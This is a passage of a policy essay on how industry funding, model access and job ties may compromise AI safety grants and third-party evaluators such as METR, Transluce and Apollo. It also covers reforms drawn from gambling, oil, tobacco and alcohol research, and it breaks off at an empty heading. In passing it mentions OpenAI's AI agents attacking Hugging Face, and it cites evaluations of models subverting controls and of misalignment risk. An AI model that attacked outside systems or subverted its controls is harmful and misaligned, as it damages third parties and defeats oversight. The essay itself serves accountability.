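The first of the seven checks is hard to apply here because AISI stated the size of OpenAI's contribution when it announced the awards, but not those of Microsoft, Anthropic or AWS. If AWS provided the full £5 million in credits and these count towards the £27 million, the known industry share is £10.6 million, or 39%. Industry's share would then exceed half if Microsoft and Anthropic together gave more than £2.9 million. If the credits came on top of the £27 million, the two companies would need to have given more than £5.4 million.

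Either outcome is possible, and the count is even harder because some of the coalition's venture capital investors may own shares in AI companies. AISI could settle the question by publishing a list of amounts.

#### The terms of a grant

AISI recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, or 4 to 6 months for those it funds directly. It pays monthly in arrears, after seeing progress reports. If a team can't finish a project, the funders may stop the money or ask for some of it back. These are normal precautions with public money, but they give the funders close control over grantees.

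Grantees are better protected than fellows in one respect, because the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation, usually a university or nonprofit, throughout the grant. An academic with a permanent post would still have a salary after a dispute with a funder.

Renewal is uncertain for everybody. When AISI announced the first awards, it said the next round would open in the summer. It later closed applications and wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

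The rules on publication are the least satisfactory part. When applicants asked whether they would need the funders' approval to publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the project and its funding source, and that researchers should check with the funder before releasing results. Companies that receive venture capital may face extra limits to protect commercial information. Recipients own what they invent, but this doesn't determine who can hold back a paper. Complete freedom to publish may therefore apply to only some of the 60 projects.

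### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Some developers also pay an organisation that rates their products. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises parents about films and technology, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test the AI products that children use. The institute has an annual budget of $20 million, and its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers.

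The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that some of its funders make products it tests. A funding effect would be easy to recognise in this case, because a lenient rating for a funder's chatbot would benefit the funder. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the institute has complete editorial independence and is solely responsible for its standards and evaluations. No current employee or affiliate of a funder may join its board of advisers.

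The technology writer John Gruber (2026) wished the institute luck but was sceptical about "the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". He was responding to Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Washington Post* columnist who had just joined the institute. Fowler had written that the funders get no say over what the institute publishes, and that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Post* hadn't softened Fowler's criticism of Amazon.

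Fowler may well be right about himself, but we can't infer much from one columnist's integrity about what the institute will test, whom it will hire or where it will set the threshold for a bad rating.

Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, raised the same worry with Bruce Reed, who leads the institute. Reed answered that Common Sense Media had rated technology products for 20 years, that companies often shouted at it for doing so, and that the public could judge the institute by its results. Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT-5 and Google's Gemini for schools "high risk", Anthropic's Claude "moderate risk", and xAI's Grok "unacceptable risk".

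These ratings are mildly reassuring, since a funder's product did badly. They don't test the institute itself, because Common Sense Media issued its main chatbot ratings before the launch. A fairer test would follow the ratings for several years to see whether funders' products improve faster than those of companies that gave nothing. The institute would make this easier by publishing its tests and thresholds, and it plans to release open-source evaluations.

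Common Sense Media has another tie to OpenAI, one of the funders. In January 2026, the two merged their competing California ballot proposals on children's AI safety and campaigned together for the combined measure. Reed says the institute will leave advocacy to its parent organisation. That helps, but the parent would still find it awkward to condemn a political ally's product.

The institute compares itself to independent crash tests for cars, which is a stricter standard than it may have intended. In the United States, crash-test ratings come from the federal government and from a body funded by insurers, who save money when cars are safer. Car makers don't pay either one to do the testing.

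### The checks on the public record

The table applies the seven checks to the programmes that are still running or have projects under way. "Stated" means an organisation has promised independence but hasn't shown the contract or rule behind the promise. "Not public" means the programme's public documents don't show whether it passes the check, which counts as a fail until they do.

| Check | AI Safety Fund | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows | Alignment Project | Youth AI Safety Institute |
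|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source of money | Not public | Fail | Fail | Not public | Not public |
| 2. Agenda | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Stated |
| 3. Selection | Fail | Fail | Fail | Not public | Stated |
| 4. Access | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Pass |
| 5. Publication | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Stated |
| 6. Renewal | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Not public |
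| 7. Personal stakes | Not public | Fail | Fail | Not public | Stated |

A few of these results are close. The AI Safety Fund fails on selection because the Forum now runs it, so the sponsors would appoint any review panel. It might have passed under Meridian. The Alignment Project passes on agenda because AISI set the priorities, despite the OpenAI director among its advisers. The Youth AI Safety Institute passes on access because its testers can use the same products as any family, without a special agreement. Both fellowships fail on personal stakes because the sponsor's employees supervise research that may evaluate the sponsor's models. The Superalignment Fast Grants would have failed on selection, and the one-year student fellowships would also have failed on renewal.

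The fellowships fail more checks outright than the Alignment Project, partly because they are simpler and their announcements are clearer about who is in charge. The Alignment Project might pass some of the checks that are still unanswered. AISI describes its funding agreement as typically not negotiable, which suggests a standard text. If AISI published that text and any clauses a company had added alongside the list of awards, outsiders could see which of the 60 teams need permission to publish.

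## Evaluators who depend on donations, access and future jobs

METR, one of the best-known third-party evaluators of AI models, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses a lot of free model access from them.

Refusing fees removes an evaluator's most obvious tie to the companies it evaluates. But it may still depend on donations from their shareholders, need the companies' permission to see anything important, and employ people who could soon work for them.

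### Gifts from people with AI shares

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, took no money from AI developers in 2025 but did take money from their employees. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue that year came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were all unrestricted, and Transluce refuses any funding that would give the donor editorial control or put a subject off limits.

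These donations are equity-linked, meaning they come from a person or foundation whose wealth rises and falls with the value of an AI company. The share price probably has little direct effect on revenue. If the Anthropic donors kept all their wealth in company shares and always gave away the same fraction of it, a report that cut the share price by 10% would cost Transluce 3.2% of its revenue. The bigger risk is that the donors take offence and stop giving.

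There is a decent argument for accepting this money. Employees who give to an evaluator probably want somebody to check on their employer, and a company would struggle to get dozens of private donors to jointly threaten an evaluator. But industrial selection can happen without threats. If Anthropic's staff give to the evaluators whose views of AI risk are closest to their own, those evaluators will grow faster than the rest.

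The two shares add up to 38%, which is under the limit of one half in the first of the seven checks. However, Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic last year with a fortune in shares doesn't count, and neither does an investor or a foundation that holds AI stock. If such donors supplied a fifth of the remaining 62%, people with a stake in AI companies would have provided more than half of Transluce's revenue. (Nobody could make this calculation if Transluce hadn't published its figures, which is to its credit.)

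METR is stricter. Its *Why donate?* says it can't accept donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The phrase "at the direction of" stops an employee from routing the money through a charitable fund. In an earlier fundraising post, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

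METR seems to have enough money despite the ban. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But the ban doesn't cover investors, and several of METR's supporters have links to people or firms that invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and the other investors included Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations. Schmidt's charity, Schmidt Sciences, also supports METR, as do individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

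Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

Some organisations, such as Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress and tests models, could hardly manage without Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives amounts for about $50 million of donations since 2022, and Coefficient Giving provided 96% of that, including $22.7 million in October 2026. These figures leave out small gifts and paid work, but losing this donor would still be a disaster. Unlike Transluce, Epoch also invests some of its own funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that any gains would arrive when its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a charity, but it gives Epoch a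 financial stake in the industry whose models it tests.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that these ties make the evaluators only appear independent. Bak-Coleman, who also led the studies of industry ties in social media research, describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

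They would reasonably be suspicious. One difference is that Tallinn and Moskovitz were already paying for work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, so they are unlikely to be funding evaluators to protect their shares. They still have a stake, though. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, and Bak-Coleman expected defenders to bring up transfers of this kind. After such a transfer, Moskovitz no longer gains personally when Anthropic does well, but the charity's budget still does.

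Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees are likely to grow. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic had promised to match. The company's share listing in November 2026 makes it much easier to turn these pledges into cash. An evaluator that follows METR's rule will have to turn down a growing part of the money available for AI safety, while organizations competing with it for staff may be able to accept that money.

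### FrontierMath

Publishing a list of donors helps only if people see it in time. Epoch learned this with FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems released in November 2024 as a test for AI models. The problems were secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support for the work.

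The dispute began in January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong pointed out how late Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known that OpenAI was paying, or that it could see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

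There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI's higher score came from a different version with more computing power, so the gap has an innocent explanation. The late disclosure harmed the contributors, because a mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI can't take the work back. Readers who learned about the sponsor a month late could still discount the result.

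Epoch has since started disclosing more. It now lists its work for OpenAI, which in 2026 included an audit of FrontierMath's data, and promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data access agreements. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $70,000 to improve FrontierMath.

### Promises of employee-like access

Epoch could write its problems without OpenAI's help, but an evaluator who wants to know how a developer trains and monitors its models needs inside access. An embedded evaluator works within the developer, with nearly the same access as an employee.

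In a September 2026 essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators "such as METR" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process and finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar promise. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because details had just emerged of how its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

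Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor has legal authority, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This seems right, but Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the proposal looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. An evaluator with no power to stop anything can still tell the public what it found, which is useful until there is a regulator.

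Evaluators quickly set out the terms they wanted. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions. The table compares these with the terms Transluce accepted for a six-week pilot at OpenAI, as described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

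| Condition in the letter | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have full editorial control, no other significant business with AI companies, and no reward that depends on their findings | Transluce has editorial control and takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff |
| Companies embed several organisations with different expertise | OpenAI chose four |
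| Companies may redact only to protect a few critical interests, within a time limit | OpenAI may request redactions of any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report | Transluce can take complaints to a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, but lists no protection against retaliation |
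| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on any further request |

Many of the people who wrote the letter run the organisations that would do the embedding, so they have an interest too. But any serious auditor would ask for these conditions.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI on access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is an odd choice by the Forum's standard, because it has a large business helping clients use Anthropic's models. Anthropic itself says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

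### What OpenAI's four assessors got

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names the other three assessors as METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain publicly what limits it worked under. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it looks bad.

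Apollo can't publish anything based on its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the rule quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, no substantive discussion can take place until OpenAI has been brought in.

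This would discourage the very employees who have something awkward to say. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with staff "help you find your blind spots". She added that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, and there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

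The reply is fair up to a point, and OpenAI acted voluntarily, but the pilots don't provide the employee-like access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst of the restrictions. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so some of the most relevant findings may concern unreleased models. Transluce can send those findings to the board committee, but the public will see only the findings about released models.

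Goodfire looks the least like an independent check. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to fix problems, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it might receive another such offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

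### Being invited back

Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December 2026 and last six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be writing its first report at about the time it is negotiating the fuller assessment.

This puts an evaluator in much the same position as a scientist waiting to hear about a grant renewal. Suppose a developer has a 90% chance of inviting an evaluator back after each assessment. The evaluator can expect nine more assessments before the invitations stop. If a harsh report permanently lowers that chance to 60%, it can expect only one and a half. The numbers are made up, but they show how an evaluator can lose most of its future work after a modest drop in a company's goodwill.

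Access can influence evaluators more than money does. A researcher who loses a grant can apply to another funder, but only Anthropic can let an evaluator see inside Anthropic. Even an evaluator who cares only about public safety might soften a paragraph to keep that access next year, when the models will be more dangerous.

METR's evaluations have depended largely on developers' permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, of which 12 were partnerships with the developer. The three without company involvement were all of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, which anyone can download. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about one of the partnerships, a June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

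So far, though, METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of using AI to automate its own research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR thought a staff survey Anthropic relied on was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than before.

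A company that dropped a respected evaluator after a bad review would also attract attention. Transluce has made this more likely by reserving the right to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. That helps protect against an open refusal, but it helps less against a company that approves everything this time and then quietly lets the follow-up lapse, because companies can always find an innocent reason to change their plans. The problem would go away entirely only if someone other than the company assigned the evaluators.

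### Old employers, job talks and relatives' shares

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' independence, has many loopholes. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and uses money from one of its investors to set up an organisation to evaluate it. During the evaluation, his sister offers him a job at the company at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this.

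The most serious gap concerns jobs. The checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer no. Medical journals ask about the past 36 months, and *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, asks about the past 48.

Bak-Coleman gives three cases. One evaluator in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. OpenAI lists a researcher who had advised it on persuasion risks as a contributor to its safety documentation for GPT-4o. That researcher later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR, and contributed to a report on the risks at four developers, including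 OpenAI. His old job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

The job talks are the most troubling, because the evaluator had something to gain from Anthropic while judging it. But Bak-Coleman's source for them is METR's own disclosure, published with the assessment. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general and to answer a list of specific questions, and METR disclosed more than the applicable question required. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Many would, so although METR was right to disclose the talks, it would have been better to keep that person off the assessment.

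*Wired* reported in December 2025 that Cunningham had left OpenAI after complaining internally that its economic research team was being pulled towards advocacy for the company. If that experience biased Cunningham at all, it was probably against OpenAI. Readers should still know about a recent job, because they can't otherwise allow for bias in either direction.

Another objection, from Bak-Coleman, is that AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation to control the evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor to do so. The example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and had Anthropic as an investor in April 2025. Bak-Coleman concedes that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic was one of several investors in a $50 million round. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Disclosure seems sufficient for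 a small stake, but a large one ought to disqualify an evaluator.

The rules on family are also narrow. Transluce, whose policy follows AEF-1, bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating its systems, and it counts shares held by a spouse, partner or dependant. It doesn't count a sibling's shares, and it doesn't cover friendships, which may matter more in a field this small. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that people would generally see a conflict of interest in an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

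METR's best defence for hiring former employees of AI companies is that it needs them. Its earlier fundraising post explained that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire researchers who might otherwise work for those companies. This is a good reason not to ban former employees from evaluation, but it doesn't justify leaving last year's employer out of the AEF-1 checklist. Two more questions could close most of the gap, one about work for any developer in the past three or four years and one about current job talks or offers. OpenAI's rules for its embedded assessors already have a section on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

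Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies and that it can't address the hope of future access. The first problem is easy to fix, at least for large gifts, because an evaluator can ask its main funders what they own and publish the answer. No disclosure form can fix the second, because every evaluator hopes to be invited back.

### Have these ties softened the findings?

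METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report suggests that dependence on the company hadn't made METR timid. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they might act on goals their developers didn't intend. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

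Anthropic had the right to block publication of METR's review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all its conclusions.

The reviewers still saw more than the public did, because they worked from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples the company had left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, someone who read only the public report would have had no way of knowing that it gave too good an impression.

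On 5 November, METR published two more documents about Anthropic, this time on the use of AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The other document, an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. It came out in the same month as Anthropic's share listing, when the company had strong reasons to avoid controversy.

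This is good evidence that METR doesn't simply tell Anthropic what it wants to hear, but weaker evidence that the ties have no effect. In both reviews of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, the conclusion the company most needed. METR may well be right, and nothing in the reviews suggests otherwise. But the hard case for any evaluator will be a finding that a model is too dangerous to release, and METR has not yet published one about a partner.

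Outsiders also can't repeat the work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible and, if true, a good reason on both safety and commercial grounds. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so readers have to rely on the judgement of the people who saw it, one of whom was discussing a job with Anthropic.

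## Levies, endowments and assigned funding

Disclosure can't stop evaluators from hoping the company will invite them back, so the alternative is to take some decisions away from the company. A law can force it to pay, a contract can commit its money years in advance, and an outside body can choose who receives the money or who inspects the product. Other industries have tried versions of each, with mixed results.

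### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, Britain's Gambling Commission required betting companies to donate to research, education or treatment, but let them choose the amount. Researchers applied for grants from charities that depended on these donations, mainly GambleAware. In Times Higher Education's *Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy* (2025), Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, complained that the industry had always been comfortable with studies of what is wrong with individual gamblers, but had been less receptive to research suggesting that the companies might be responsible for harm.

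A compulsory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what they keep after paying out winnings. Betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%, and bingo halls pay 0.2%. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the forecast of £90 million to £100 million reported by Times Higher Education.

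The government decided in advance that treatment would get 50% of the money, prevention 30% and research 20%, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, which decides what to commission. UKRI puts the programme's average budget at £20 million a year from 2025 to 2030.

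A betting company that dislikes a study can no longer stop paying or switch to a friendlier charity. A compulsory levy therefore deserves to pass the first of the seven checks, even though the programme would fail if we applied that check literally, because all the money still comes from one industry. The check limits one side's share of the funding because that side might leave, and a betting company can't leave the levy without giving up its licence.

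The argument about the research agenda continued under the levy. In June 2025, UKRI invited bids for a £10 million research centre and listed as essential partnerships with organisations outside universities, which could include industry. Critics also thought some research themes suited betting companies. UKRI revised the details seven times by mid-August. It said it didn't require anyone to work with the gambling industry, and would permit such work only when the research couldn't be done without it, and then only for a limited time and purpose. UKRI also bars companies that pay the levy from hosting awards or receiving funding.

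In the other dispute, some academics wanted UKRI to exclude anyone whom GambleAware or similar bodies had recently funded, for at least three years. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths, said five years was good practice in fields where an industry's profits had paid for research into its harms. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth, replied that it was hard to think of a gambling researcher who had never received GambleAware money.

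Both have a point. If the old system selected researchers whose approach suited the industry, changing the source of the money won't change the approach for years, because the same people will write the best applications. But banning them would leave hardly anyone to do the work. It would be more sensible to let these researchers apply but keep them off the panels that choose the projects. The government decided that organisations funded through GambleAware could apply, and Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* records that the new funders were still developing common rules on declaring interests.

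The centre opened in May 2026. Four universities run it, and it coordinates 19 research partnerships, according to the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre*. It is too early to tell whether their findings will differ from those of the old system.

### BP's promise after the oil spill

A company can also commit to funding research without a law requiring it. In May 2010, about a month after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded and oil began spilling into the Gulf of Mexico, BP promised $500 million over ten years for research into the spill's effects. The pledge became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative.

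A board of 20 scientists decided how to spend the money. BP appointed half of them, and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five Gulf states, appointed the other half. Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, chaired the board. Researchers could publish without BP's approval and had to make their data public.

BP kept paying and the programme ran until 2020, even though some of the findings can't have pleased the company. In February 2020, for example, a team led from the University of Miami reported that toxic oil had spread beyond the area visible from satellites.

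BP's good behaviour here probably owed more to the contract than to the company's character. In the summer of 2010, BP was also recruiting scientists to help with its legal defence over the same spill. The *Press-Register*, a newspaper in Mobile, Alabama, reported that those contracts barred the scientists from publishing or discussing their data for at least three years.

The design had flaws. BP could appoint half the board, so the design would fail the third of the seven checks, which requires a panel the sponsor doesn't appoint. Negotiations over control of the money lasted until March 2011, about eight months after BP capped the well, and the oil was dispersing in the meantime. A fixed sum also runs out, which is tolerable for a single oil spill. But AI developers release new models every few months, and a fund that closed after ten years would leave the later ones unexamined.

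Independent funding also does not protect researchers from other kinds of pressure. Two oceanographers at Woods Hole helped the government estimate the size of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In 2012, they wrote that BP had used a subpoena to obtain more than 3,000 of their confidential emails.

### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017, Philip Morris International pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in all, to a new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which would fund research into ending smoking. The foundation was formally independent of the company, and its first president, Derek Yach, had helped to create the World Health Organization's treaty on tobacco control.

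The World Health Organization announced within weeks that it would not work with the foundation and advised governments not to either. It pointed out that Philip Morris was still fighting the policies known to reduce smoking. In January 2018, the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada said they would not take the foundation's money.

The foundation's mission included helping smokers switch to less harmful products, and Philip Morris was selling a heated tobacco device as one of these, so even honest research on the subject could be good for its business. That is a reason to reject the research before anyone has done it, though doing so may seem unfair. The boycott also affected who was left to apply. If most tobacco researchers refuse a sponsor's money, those who accept will tend to be the ones who already see the industry as part of the solution, which is another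 case of industrial selection.

The foundation's early spending didn't help its reputation. Tess Legg and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2019 that the foundation's tax return for 2018 showed about $7.6 million spent on communications and $6.5 million on research grants.

A long-term funding commitment protects researchers only if the sponsor can't renegotiate it. The company and the foundation agreed in 2020 to reduce the promised payments, then ended the agreement early in 2023 with a final payment of $122.5 million. The foundation later changed its name and said it would take no more tobacco money.

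BP's programme gained acceptance partly because state governments chose half the board and because its subject was the damage BP had done. Philip Morris chose a subject that could help sell its next product. The company also had a history with the Frank Statement, which bylaws could not change.

### The alcohol trial

Putting a public agency between the sponsor and the scientists isn't always enough to protect the scientists' independence, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed in 2018, though it sounds safer than relying on a new foundation.

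The NIH had planned a $100 million trial of moderate drinking. About 7,800 people at high risk of heart disease would either have one drink a day or abstain, for an average of six years. Five drinks companies, including Anheuser-Busch InBev and Heineken, pledged $67.7 million through the Foundation for the NIH, a charity that raises private money for the agency and was supposed to keep donors away from the science.

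In March 2018, *The New York Times* reported that NIH officials and scientists had courted the drinks companies years earlier and suggested that the trial could show the benefits of moderate drinking. An NIH review found that staff had hidden these contacts from colleagues and favoured one researcher, Kenneth Mukamal of Harvard, before the competition for the grant opened. The reviewers also worried that the trial was too small and too short to detect some harms, such as cancer, but could still have detected a benefit to the heart. Francis Collins, the NIH director, ended the trial in June, when it had enrolled only 105 people.

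The formal firewall failed because officials had to persuade the companies to donate, which gave the officials a reason to offer a trial the companies would like. A levy removes that reason because the companies must pay anyway.

Reporters used freedom of information law to get the emails, and the trial ended three months after the first story. The agency deserves some credit for this. The public waited four decades to learn as much about the tobacco industry's Council. A public body can fail in the same ways as a private one, but outsiders are more likely to find out.

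### Three proposals for AI

Writers on AI policy have proposed versions of all these designs. Most of these proposals concern audits of AI companies rather than research grants, because dependence on the company is greatest in audits.

#### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a new federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the AI companies that opt in, and act as a neutral go-between that assigns auditors to audits.

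Assignment is the most valuable part. Suppose ten accredited auditors are equally qualified and the clearinghouse picks one by lottery for each audit. Each auditor would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the next job whether their last report was harsh or flattering, so the hope of being hired again would no longer give them a reason to flatter.

A real clearinghouse couldn't rely on a simple lottery, since a team that knows about cyberattacks may know nothing about biological viruses. Each specialist pool might hold only two or three organisations, and a company would soon know them all. Assignment would still help, because the company couldn't drop the organisation it liked least.

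The opt-in fee is the weak point, because companies could presumably also opt out, and they would be most tempted to do so after a bad audit. Britain replaced a gambling system that had relied for years on the industry's goodwill. An opt-in fee makes sense as a first step, or if membership brings something companies can't do without, such as the right to sell to the government.

#### A pooled fund

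In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggest that developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which the industry could start without a new law. They estimate that each of the top companies would pay about $10 million to $50 million, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, and note that large American companies pay their financial auditors similar sums.

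An independent nonprofit would run the fund and, with advice from industry and civil society, select and pay the assessors. Assessors could work on the same company only for a set period. They would also have a protected channel for reporting interference.

The proposed rate, 0.05% of capital spending, is modest. A British online betting company pays 1.1% of its gross yield, and a fifth of that (0.22% of yield) goes to research, although yield and capital spending are different bases. Even at 0.05%, a single company's minimum payment would roughly match the entire original AI Safety Fund.

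Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial funding, and they cite the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. Meridian had announced its closure before they published on 31 July 2025, so a pooled fund would need its own board instead of an outside contractor.

#### Assurance levels

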